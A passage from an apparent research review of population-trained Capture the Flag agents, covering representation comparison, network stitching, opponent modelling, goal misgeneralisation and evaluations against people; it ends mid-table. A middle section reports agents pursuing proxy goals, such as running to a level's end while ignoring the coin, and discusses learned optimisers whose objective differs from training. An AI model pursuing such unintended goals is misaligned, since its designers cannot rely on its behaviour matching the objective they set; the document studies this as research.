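Each pair of rows in the recorded activity must also come from the same input. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) examines a comparison that doesn't meet this condition, between a network's activity on familiar game levels and its activity on new ones. The similarity scores were well above chance, but only because the paired rows came from the same moments in an episode. Shuffling the rows on one side cut the score at least fivefold in one game. To compare two FTW agents, researchers would need to feed the same recorded match, from the same player's viewpoint, through both networks.

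### What separate training runs have in common

CKA became popular through work on image classifiers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) reports that it consistently matched corresponding layers in networks trained from different random weights. Architecture also affects how similar representations are. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), separately trained recurrent networks clustered by architecture, even when they had learned the same task.

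The reinforcement learning method also affects how agents represent their environment. Halvagal and colleagues compared how similar a network's activity was for pairs of places in the maze. The DQN network represented two places alike when they occupied equivalent positions in the maze's symmetrical layout, while the PPO network did so when they called for the same action. Only 5% of the pairs that called for the same action were also equivalent in layout, so these are clearly different ways of organising the maze. A third method, which estimates values like DQN but collects its experience like PPO, gave the same result as DQN. This suggests that the difference comes from what the agent learns to compute rather than how it gathers data.

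The same method can give different results if the runs arrive at different policies. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes PPO experiments by Shi and colleagues in which agents with a very narrow internal layer initially favoured different actions and later combined features in different ways.

The evidence of convergence is better for networks that learn to predict an environment. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on five simulated tasks, including mazes and pushing objects. Each predictor received its images through one of several ready-made vision networks. The researchers measured how often two predictors placed the same situations close together. This agreement usually fell at first below that between the vision networks themselves, then often rose as the predictors trained, so the later similarity wasn't simply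 inherited from the vision networks. But predictors that used ResNet, a vision network of an older design, never came to resemble the others.

A study of an FTW population would need the same kind of baseline, with similarity between members measured just after copying and again later. Such a study may not have been published. *Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games* (2023) comes fairly close. It uses CKA to compare policies for games with *N* and *N* + 1 players, but a single network generates both policies, so they are not independent learners either.

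### Joining two networks

A functional test for shared representations is to join the front half of one agent's network to the back half of another's. If the joined agent plays well, the back half can use what the front half produces.

In the example above, agents 1 and 2 have a CKA of 1, but connecting agent 1's front half directly to agent 2's back half would fail. Suppose the teammate has the flag and the agent is away from its base. Agent 1's front half outputs (1, −1). In agent 2's arrangement, those numbers mean that the agent is at home and give no information about the flag. Replacing the two numbers with their sum and difference would give (0, 2), which represents the situation correctly in agent 2's arrangement.

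*R3L* (2024) reports that agents trained from different random starts or under different conditions develop distinct representations, so part of one agent's network can't simply be joined to part of another's. It proposes relative representations, which describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs. These similarities can match across two networks even when their neurons differ. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that in a car-racing game, agents joined this way lost little or no performance when their halves had trained with different background colours. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) instead fits a transformation between the representations of already trained agents, which need no special training beforehand.

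Successfully joining two models is stronger evidence than a high CKA that their representations are interchangeable, but only if the connector is simple. Li and colleagues joined their predictors with small trained networks and kept most of the planning performance for several pairs. A trained connector can perform some of the computation itself, as a large probe can.

Joining two agents' networks could also help show whether the agents share an ancestor in a game-playing population. The networks of close relatives might work when joined directly, while those of equally skilled agents from separate populations might need a transformation first.

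### One network that plays a whole population

Some methods make agents share representations by design. In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) proposed Neural Population Learning, in which a single network represents all the policies in a population. They started from PSRO, a method that trains policies one after another, each against a mixture of the earlier ones. In PSRO, a new policy usually has to relearn basic skills, and the designer has to guess when to stop training it.

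In NeuPL, policy *i* is

π_i(action | observations) = Π_θ(action | observations, σ_i),

where θ is the set of weights that all the policies share. The extra input σ_i lists how often policy *i* meets each member of the population in training. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the input (1, 0, 0) tells the network to play the policy that trains only against policy 1. If policy 1 plays rock, the network learns to play paper when it receives this input. The policies share the layers that process observations, the memory and the layers that choose actions, and σ_i enters only near the end.

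Two policies with the same σ are identical, so the number of distinct policies can grow during training. In *running-with-scissors*, a version of rock-paper-scissors where players walk around collecting hidden stocks of each item, this number levelled off at about 12, even when the network had room for more.

Liu and colleagues used this game to test whether the shared layers help with new opponents. They copied the observation layers and memory from different points in training into new agents, then trained those agents against a fixed mixture of two, four or seven policies. Agents that started from random weights learned to beat the two-policy mixture, but slowly. They failed against four or seven policies even after long training, while agents with the transferred layers learned to win.

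This is good evidence that a population can build reusable knowledge of a game. But the opponents came from a later stage of the same training run, so the transferred layers were earlier versions of the opponents' own layers. The test does not show that they would help as much against unrelated opponents.

NeuPL also beat PSRO populations of equal size, including some that had made twice as many learning updates. It just as easily beat a version of PSRO that started each new policy from the previous one's weights, so inheriting weights was not enough to match a network that kept training all its policies together. This is relevant to PBT because its agents also inherit weights. A later version, Simplex-NeuPL, trains against a wider range of opponent mixtures, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits this with making the policies more robust.

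### Sharing to save memory

In Scalable Population Training (ScaPT), all the practice partners share a recurrent network, and each has its own small two-layer network that chooses actions. The main agent, which has to learn to play with all of them, is a separate network. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, tested ScaPT on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can score up to 25 points.

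Because the partners have so much in common, they could easily become copies of one another. ScaPT therefore adds a training term that lowers the value each partner assigns to actions chosen by the others. When Hui and colleagues removed this term, the partners soon chose the same action in nearly every situation, and the main agent did worse with unfamiliar partners. Making the term ten times stronger than normal did not make the partners more varied, and they did worse in self-play.

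The main benefit of sharing was saving memory. On a machine with 128 GB of main memory and 48 GB of graphics memory, two earlier methods, TrajeDi and MEP, could fit only one practice partner in five-player Hanabi, because each partner needed its own store of experience. Agents trained with these methods averaged 4.2 and 6.7 points, respectively, when playing with 40 partners from other training methods. ScaPT could fit eight practice partners, and its agents averaged 11.4.

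Much of this advantage disappeared when every method used the shared design. In two-player Hanabi with five practice partners, ScaPT averaged 15.95 points and MEP 15.64, a difference well within the margin of error. In the five-player game, ScaPT had a clear lead with five practice partners (11.35 against 8.84) but only a small one with eight. MEP also did about the same in two-player Hanabi whether or not its partners shared a network. Sharing made larger populations practical, but there is little evidence that it produced better partners for a population of the same size. All three methods did worse with 15 partners than with eight.

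### Networks trained to predict other players

Sharing a representation with other agents is different from representing them. One neuron in the FTW agent tracked whether a teammate had the flag, and the football agents' choices depended on where other players stood. Neither finding shows that an agent represents another player's goal or strategy.

The direct approach is to train a network to predict other players. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues, introduced ToMnet, a network that predicted what other agents would do in small grid worlds. One part summarised an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes, and another summarised the current episode so far. In one test, objects changed places out of an agent's sight, and ToMnet learned to predict that the agent would still act on the old positions. The test resembles one in which psychologists ask children where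 someone will look for an object that was moved without their seeing it. ToMnet did not play in these worlds itself, so the work did not show whether such predictions help a player win.

Petran and Edelkamp (2027) tested this in a competitive game in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, a paper for a conference next May. Two players collect food on an 11-by-11 grid and see only nearby squares. A prediction module uses the learner's recent observations to map where the opponent is probably heading, and the learner receives this map as an extra input. To train the module, a program labels every step of each finished game with the food that the opponent reached next.

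The learners trained against an opponent that heads for the nearest food. Petran and Edelkamp then tested them against that opponent, another food-seeker, and a tracker that sees the whole grid and tries to reach the food nearest the learner before the learner does. The table shows how many more food items a learner with the module collected than one without it, on a map with seven scattered items. The last column gives this difference when the researchers blanked the prediction map during the test.

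| Opponent | Visibility | Advantage with predictions | Advantage with predictions blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training opponent | Low | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Training opponent | Higher | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Other food-seeker | Low | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Other food-seeker | Higher | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Low | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Higher | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Predictions helped against opponents heading for food, but hardly at all against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the tracker's target is the learner, which already knows its own position. On a map with plenty of food close together, predictions also helped little whenever the ordinary learner trained successfully, because losing one item mattered less.

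These figures come from learners that updated their values using three steps of reward. With one-step updates, the ordinary learner often trained badly, and the module helped much more. At higher visibility, the advantage over the training opponent was 1.50 items, of which 0.84 remained after blanking. The module therefore made training more stable, separately from any use of its predictions during play.

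The results on opponent modelling are inconclusive. Each setting had only three training runs, and some differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The module also used up to 50 past observations that the ordinary learner did not receive, so some of the benefit may have come from longer memory. Blanking the map gives the learner an input it never saw in training, which could by itself hurt its play. The second food-seeker was new to the learner but not to the module, whose early training included games with that type of opponent.

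### Knowledge of an opponent that arises without such training

A network may also represent an opponent's strategy without being trained to predict it. NeuPL's *running-with-scissors* agents probably do so to some extent, since they have to use which items are missing to guess what an opponent is collecting. But Liu and colleagues did not probe for this.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for such representations in three openly available language models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose between two actions, and the prompt gives the payoffs and all past moves. The opponent chooses each action with a fixed probability that the model has to work out. Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to read this probability from the model's activity just before it chose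 an action.

The probes were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked directly. But a linear predictor that used only the past moves predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, because that strategy is close to a simple count of those moves. The evidence that the models computed something themselves is stronger for the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The probes could decode the equilibrium from the models' activity, while the linear predictor did little better than chance.

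The models made limited use of what they represented about the opponent. Choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. That figure includes games in which a model had only a small chance of picking the worse action, so it doesn't measure how much payoff the models lost. Llama lost a lot, gaining only 34.4% of the available improvement over random play. Best replies to the probe's estimates would have captured 96.2% of what it missed.

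Part of the problem was that the models favoured whichever action was labelled "A", a bias unrelated to the opponent. When "A" was the best reply to the probe's estimate, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they were much less reliable when the best reply was "B".

Sobotka and colleagues also added the probe's weights to the models' activity to make them represent a different opponent strategy. In about 70% of trials, this moved a model's choices towards those it made when it actually faced such an opponent, compared with 50% expected by chance. The representation therefore has some influence on play, but not much. The models may also rely on a richer representation that the probe only partly captures. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 mini nearly closed the gap between its stated beliefs and its play in games with two actions, but not in games with three.

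An agent can play well against an opponent without a readable representation of that opponent's type. In a harder version of the game, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs. The probes identified the type poorly, sometimes barely better than chance, yet the larger models chose the best reply more often than in easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to past moves and payoffs. An FTW agent could likewise adjust to attackers and defenders by reacting to what they do, without representing which kind of player it faces.

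## Do the agents pursue the reward they were trained on?

The internal reward shaped an FTW agent's policy during training, but the policy doesn't use the reward table to choose actions during a match. The agent may therefore pursue something other than that reward. Its win record can't show which, because an agent that pursued victory, one that pursued rewarded events and one that merely had good habits could all win equally often.

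### The argument that a trained agent may have a different goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument that a trained system's objective may differ from the one used to train it.

1. Training judges a network by its behaviour. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network according to the reward its actions earn, however the network arrived at those actions.
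2. Several goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then lead to the same actions.
3. The network may itself be an optimiser, which means that it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.
4. If so, that objective is whichever one training happened to find. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might skilfully make for the red objects.

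The third step is the least certain. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, so good performance doesn't show that a network is one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching, not the cap. A network might likewise play well by following a large set of learned rules. Hubinger and colleagues accept this, so they distinguish the objective a network uses internally from its behavioural objective, which is the one its behaviour appears to serve. Even a system that isn't an optimiser, such as a bottle cap, has a behavioural objective, though it may be trivial.

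Population-based training adjusts the FTW agent's internal reward, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise it, so a mismatch can arise in two places. The internal reward may be a poor stand-in for winning, and the policy may pursue something other than the internal reward.

### The reply that a policy need not contain an objective

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is a signal that changes the network, and objects to treating it as something a trained agent seeks. If an agent receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever led the agent to notice the rubbish and pick it up. It would strengthen a tendency to seek reward only if that tendency had already helped to choose the action.

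Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the maze, selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it.

Turner agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that an agent need not pursue its reward, but they differ on what it might learn to do instead. Hubinger and colleagues consider a learned optimiser, a network that searches for ways to achieve an objective, whereas Turner describes many learned responses, each triggered by particular situations, that need not add up to one objective.

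Turner limits his claim to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The pseudonymous writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs require, among other things, that the agent try every action often enough in every situation. An agent can do this in a small grid world, but Capture the Flag has far too many situations.

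The FTW agent is a slightly awkward case for Turner's argument because its network receives the previous step's reward as an input, so it could have learned a policy that responds to reward itself. Researchers could test for this by feeding false rewards into the network during a match and checking whether the agent repeats what it did just before each one.

Evidence from inside a network could help decide between the two views if it showed the network comparing plans by how well they achieve some goal. The closest example is the Sokoban agent, whose planning Bush and colleagues liken to a search algorithm. That makes it something like the optimiser in the third step, but they identified its plans and not a score that the network uses to rank them. Behaviour in unfamiliar situations also helps, since an optimiser should find new ways to reach its goal, while triggered habits should go wrong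 when the usual cues are missing or misleading.

### Coins, corners and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments designed to detect deep reinforcement learning agents pursuing the wrong goal. Each agent trained in a game where the same behavior achieved two goals, then played a version where the two goals required different behavior.

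| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with two objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
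| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, the agent has to dodge enemies and obstacles. After training for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, it still dodged them well in the test but went to the wrong place. The variety among the training levels did not prevent this error, although placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced it.

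In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and got the same result. They also found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected it wherever it was.

The original agent may have had some interest in the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible and could be reached only by accident. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that a small advantage of this kind may instead arise because the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

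The CoinRun agent's policy and value function tracked different things. In 950 images, the value estimate was highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The value function seemed to assign high value to touching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. An agent following the value estimate would have stopped there, but this one walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The FTW agent's policy may likewise pursue something other than the internal reward its value function predicts, even if those predictions are good.

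The keys experiment is the most similar to Capture the Flag. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and keys were useful only for that, much as picking up a flag helps a team win because it can lead to a capture. The agent still collected more keys than it needed. An FTW agent has a stronger reason to develop such a habit, because it is rewarded for the pick-up itself.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned to reach one object, and the other 96 learned to reach one object and then another. Brown and Young then tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

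The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young scored each object using some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Langosco and colleagues saw the reverse in their maze, where the agent chose the object of the familiar colour 89% of the time. The feature an agent uses evidently depends on the details of the objects and the training.

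Goals learned early also persisted. After training on a second object, an agent still favoured features of the first, even those the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new feature less, so reversing the order of training could change its final preferences.

FTW agents experienced a milder form of this. Their reward for picking up the flag was large early in training and later shrank, but each copied agent inherited a policy trained under the earlier weights. If the maze result also applies here, a fully trained FTW agent may pursue flags more than it would if it had been trained only on its final rewards.

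### Steering a maze agent from the inside

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues examined one of the maze networks, which had been trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five block of squares at the upper right. They tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the upper-right corner.

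The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them. A simple model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one goal, rather than only going to the corner, and that the situation determines which it pursues.

A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Eleven of these channels had high activity where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity in these eleven with activity from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

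They could also steer the agent by setting one number out of 32,768 to +5.5, which often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. This worked best for places near the route to the upper right corner. Changing all eleven channels was only slightly more effective than changing one. Moving the real cheese was more effective than either, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

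These interventions show that the location of the cheese drives the agent's choices. They fit Turner's view at least as well as the idea that the agent has a single inner objective, because a network could produce this behaviour by combining a pull towards nearby cheese with a pull towards the corner. The experiments do not show that the network searches through plans.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the reward

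Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour would leave its reward uncertain, because many reward functions make the same policy best. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a much larger family. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state of the game a number. Then, whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, add to its reward

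F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The choice of potential does not change the best policy. Over a whole game, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, and the discounting makes the two terms cancel. If the potential is 0 when the game ends, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless more is known about the environment.

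A one-player flag game shows how misleading this can be. The game has three states: the flag is at its base, the agent is carrying it, or the agent has captured it and the game is over. Let γ be 0.9, let a capture earn 1, and let Φ be 1 while the agent carries the flag and 0 otherwise.

| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the flag at its base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
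| Pick up the flag | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Keep holding it | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Drop it, so that it returns to base | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| Capture it | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

Under both rewards, the best policy is to pick up the flag and capture it at once, even though the new reward counts only the pick-up. Someone watching a perfect player therefore could not tell which reward it was trained on.

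The penalty for dropping the flag is essential here because it makes picking up the flag and dropping it again earn 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Suppose a designer instead keeps the original reward and adds 0.9 for each pick-up, without the penalty. An agent that picks up the flag and captures it then earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, while one that keeps picking it up and dropping it forever earns 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. The pick-up reward in Capture the Flag is closer to this second case. The FTW agents received a penalty when an opponent tagged them with the flag, but nothing in the method made that penalty cancel the reward exactly. Their reward weights could therefore affect which policy was best, and a suitable test could tell some goals apart.

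### Working backwards from behaviour to a goal

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from behaviour. In a typical method, they propose a reward, calculate how an agent pursuing it would act, and adjust the reward until the predicted actions match the recorded ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards can fit the behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data.

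Observing an agent in more varied conditions narrows the set of rewards that could explain its behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if an agent learns with a bonus for varying its actions, its reward can be worked out up to a constant from its behaviour under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. The FTW agents learned on a great variety of maps, which should help. But the result assumes that the agent plays optimally for its reward, and nobody knows how far the FTW agents fall short of that.

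Inferring an agent's reward from its play is harder when there are other players, because the best action depends on what they do. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) constructs the set of all rewards that could explain the recorded play, without picking one. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks only a reward that would lead to roughly the same best replies as the true one. Even this can be impossible when all the evidence comes from one fixed pair of policies.

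Inverse reinforcement learning also takes for granted that the agent has a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead ask how much a proposed goal helps to predict what the agent does. For a goal *U*, they consider a family of policies π_β that range from always choosing the worst action for *U* (β = −∞), through choosing at random (β = 0), to always choosing the best (β = ∞). Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes the member of this family that best predicts the agent's actual policy π and compares it with random guessing:

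MEG_U(π) = max over β of 𝔼_π[ Σ ( log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/number of actions) ) ].

Suppose cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices averages −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG doesn't distinguish between pursuing a goal and reliably thwarting it.

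A high score means only that the goal predicts behaviour well in the situations tested. The network may not represent the goal, and the agent may not pursue it elsewhere. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, agents played optimally for a reward that covered several neighbouring squares. They always went to the nearest of these, so a goal that covered only the nearest squares predicted their behaviour better than the reward did.

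They prove that if an agent's actions can affect one outcome only through another, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. This is a particular problem in Capture the Flag, where the players' actions affect who wins only through the final score. An agent that cared only about winning would therefore appear at least as goal-directed towards some goal defined by the number of captures, so comparing the two measurements could not show that it was pursuing the win.

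An agent may also have the expected goal but a mistaken view of the situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to reconstruct a language model's internal map of a grid world, then assesses whether the model's moves make sense on that map, even if they fail on the real one. An FTW agent that ran to an empty flag stand would need the same check, since it might have the wrong goal or might not have registered that the flag had moved.

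### Telling the candidate goals apart in Capture the Flag

An FTW agent might pursue the rewarded events, weighted as in its own reward table. It might pursue winning, which the outer search selected for. Or it might have habits that helped with both during training, such as taking any flag it holds to the room in its team's colour.

According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), misgeneralisation is a particular danger when the true goal and its proxy almost never conflict in training but conflict nearly all the time afterwards. Capture the Flag is a less clear case, because a team can pick up more flags than its opponents and still lose. After such a match, reinforcement learning would still have strengthened the rewarded pick-ups, while the outer search would have counted a defeat. The method therefore pushes the agent towards two goals, and there is no obvious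 way to predict which had more influence on the finished policy.

A modified map could separate pick-ups from winning. Suppose the opponents' flag jumps back to its stand three seconds after the agent picks it up, unless the agent has left the room by then. The jump doesn't count as a return by the opponents, so it brings no penalty. Carrying the flag home takes 20 seconds, and the opponents are certain to capture one flag during the match. An agent that stays in the room can pick up the flag repeatedly, but its team will lose unless its teammate scores.

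*Quake*'s default scoring gives 1 point for a pick-up and 6 for a capture. Under the FTW agents' discounting, a reward three seconds away keeps 64% of its value and one 20 seconds away keeps 5%. Ignoring all other events, staying in the room for a pick-up every three seconds is worth about 2.7 points. Carrying flags home is worth only about 1.3, including 1 for the first pick-up, so an agent that pursued its discounted reward would stay. A real test would replace the default points with the agent's own reward weights, and might need a different delay.

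An agent that carried the flag home could be pursuing victory or following a habit, so a second map is needed to distinguish the two. In this map, the team's own flag is moved from the coloured base room to a plain room nearby, and the agent can capture only by going there. Each candidate explanation implies a different pattern of behaviour across the two maps.

| What the agent pursues | Flag that jumps back | Own flag moved |
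|---|---|---|
| Rewarded events | Stays and picks it up repeatedly | Takes the captured flag to its own flag |
| Winning | Carries it home | Takes the captured flag to its own flag |
| Habit of going to the coloured room | Carries it home | Takes the captured flag to the coloured room |

An agent that grabs any flag in sight out of habit would also stay in the room on the first map. Varying the delay before the flag returns would help distinguish this habit from pursuing reward. With the default points, staying earns more reward than leaving only if the flag returns within about ten seconds. An agent pursuing its reward should therefore start carrying the flag home when the delay exceeds roughly that length, while an agent acting from habit would have no reason to change its behavior then.

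During training, no FTW agent encountered a flag that jumps back, so an agent that never exploited one might not have learned what it does. The agent's memory gives it some chance to notice during a match, and researchers could use probes to check whether its network encodes that the flag is back. Without such a check, carrying the flag home would be weak evidence that the agent pursues winning.

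Jaderberg and colleagues describe no test of this kind among their main results, and nobody may have run one. The agents in the maze and CoinRun experiments trained alone in single-player games. DeepMind tested its agents on new maps and with unfamiliar players, but the rules stayed the same, so picking up flags, capturing them and winning were still largely correlated.

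## How well do population-trained agents play against unfamiliar opponents?

DeepMind's FTW agents beat pairs of human players by a wide margin on maps that neither side had seen. But two professional game testers who could replay one map for six hours learned to beat the agents consistently. The agents' win rates therefore measure how they do against opponents who have had little chance to study them, and don't show how much a determined opponent could gain.

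### Matches with people on new maps

Jaderberg and colleagues ran five tournaments with 40 people, eight in each, who all had experience of first-person video games. They warmed up with two matches against medium-strength scripted bots, then played seven matches in random teams, with and against other people, FTW agents and FTW agents without the temporal hierarchy. Nobody told them what kinds of agent they were playing with, and they could not talk to one another. Each match used a newly generated indoor maze.

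When two FTW agents played two people, the agents captured 16 more flags on average. People beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then they had a 5% chance of winning.

Jaderberg and colleagues take the mixed teams' wins as a sign that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, but the win rates alone do not show this. The mixed teams' 5% chance of winning means odds of 1 to 19. If a team's strength is the sum of its players' strengths, as the Elo ratings assume, replacing the agent with a second person lowers the odds to 1 to 361, a chance of about 0.3%. We would then expect pairs of people to win almost never, even if agents did nothing special to help a human teammate. The sample was also small. Forty people playing seven matches each fill only 280 player slots, spread over several combinations of teammates and opponents, so the 5% may come from only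 a few wins.

The agents had trained only in teams of two, in mazes 13 or 17 squares across, but they also played well in teams of one to four and in mazes up to 21 squares across.

### Two testers look for a weakness

In the main text of their preprint, Jaderberg and colleagues write that two professional game testers won only 25% of their matches against a fixed pair of FTW agents and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. The supplement describes two tests with very different results.

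In the first test, the testers played every match on the same map, an especially complex one that the agents had not trained on. After six hours, they could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and they talked to each other during matches so that they could capture flags while avoiding those routes. In the second test, the map changed with every match, and the testers found no strategy that worked consistently. The 25% figure comes from this second test. The twelve hours probably cover both tests, though the supplement does not say how long the second one lasted.

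The main text leaves out the defeat on the fixed map. IEEE Spectrum noted that the *Science* article also left it out, and that the result appeared only in a supplementary document.

The two tests suggest that changing the map makes the agents' habits harder to exploit without removing them. The agents had stopped learning, so they kept preferring the same routes no matter how often the testers avoided them. On a new map, the testers had to work out the agents' preferred routes again within five minutes. An opponent that could predict an agent's route from the layout of any maze might beat the agents on new maps too.

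The testers' 25% win rate is much better than the record of the pairs in the tournament, but the cause is unclear because the testers were professionals, could talk to each other and had hours of practice. The number of matches may also have been small. Four wins and one draw in 16 matches would give these percentages, though so would some larger totals.

### How much was fast reactions and accurate aim?

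The agents might have won because they were faster and more accurate than people, rather than because they had better tactics. FTW agents succeeded in 80% of their tagging attempts, compared with 48% for people. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, while people took 559. People had an advantage at long range, where they made 17% of their tags and agents made 0.5%.

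To test this explanation, Jaderberg and colleagues had a program cancel some of the agents' tags at random in matches against medium-strength bots. The agents won essentially every match at their normal accuracy and about 90% when their accuracy fell to 40%. At human-like accuracy, they still beat the bots more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was about the same. Accurate aim therefore explains part of their advantage, and perhaps much of their lead in flags.

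The researchers also tested slower tagging. The agents' results got worse only when a successful tag took more than 375 milliseconds on average, and at 448 milliseconds they still won 85% of matches. The agents were not trained further to adapt their tactics, so these figures probably underestimate how well a slower or less accurate agent could play.

In a later experiment in 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues removed this problem by training agents that saw everything with a delay of 267 milliseconds, close to the reaction time of people who play video games. Strong human players won 21% of their matches against these agents, intermediate players 12%, and the testers 30%. The delayed agents and the people made similar numbers of tags, but the agents captured, picked up and recovered more flags. This is the best evidence that the agents' advantage came partly from tactics or navigation.

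### Fetching flags without opponents

The flag-fetching test also included scripted bots and agents trained only on fetching. Jaderberg and colleagues averaged the results over ten thousand matches in unfamiliar mazes.

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play + reward shaping | 9 |
| Scripted bots | 14 |
| PBT + reward shaping | 14 |
| FTW without temporal hierarchy | 23 |
| FTW without temporal hierarchy, trained only on fetching | 30 |
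| FTW | 37 |
| FTW, trained only on fetching | 44 |

The FTW agent collected 84% as many flags as the version trained specifically for the task. It also beat a task-trained version that lacked the hierarchy, so network design mattered more here than practice at the task. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the full agent's advantage to a way of coordinating in the maze that the simpler versions did not learn.

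This is good evidence that the policy transfers to a simpler version of the game, but it doesn't show how well the agents play with or against unfamiliar players, because there are no opponents and each agent's teammate is a copy of itself.

### Measuring how much agents rely on familiar co-players

An agent can overfit to its co-players, meaning it learns to play well with the agents it trained with but does worse with others. Joint policy correlation measures this. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced it for two-player games in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They repeat the same training several times with different random starts, and each run produces a player 1 and a player 2 that learned together. The researchers then pair every player 1 with every player 2, have each pair play 100 episodes, and record the pair's average total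 reward in a table. Here is an invented example with three runs.

| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
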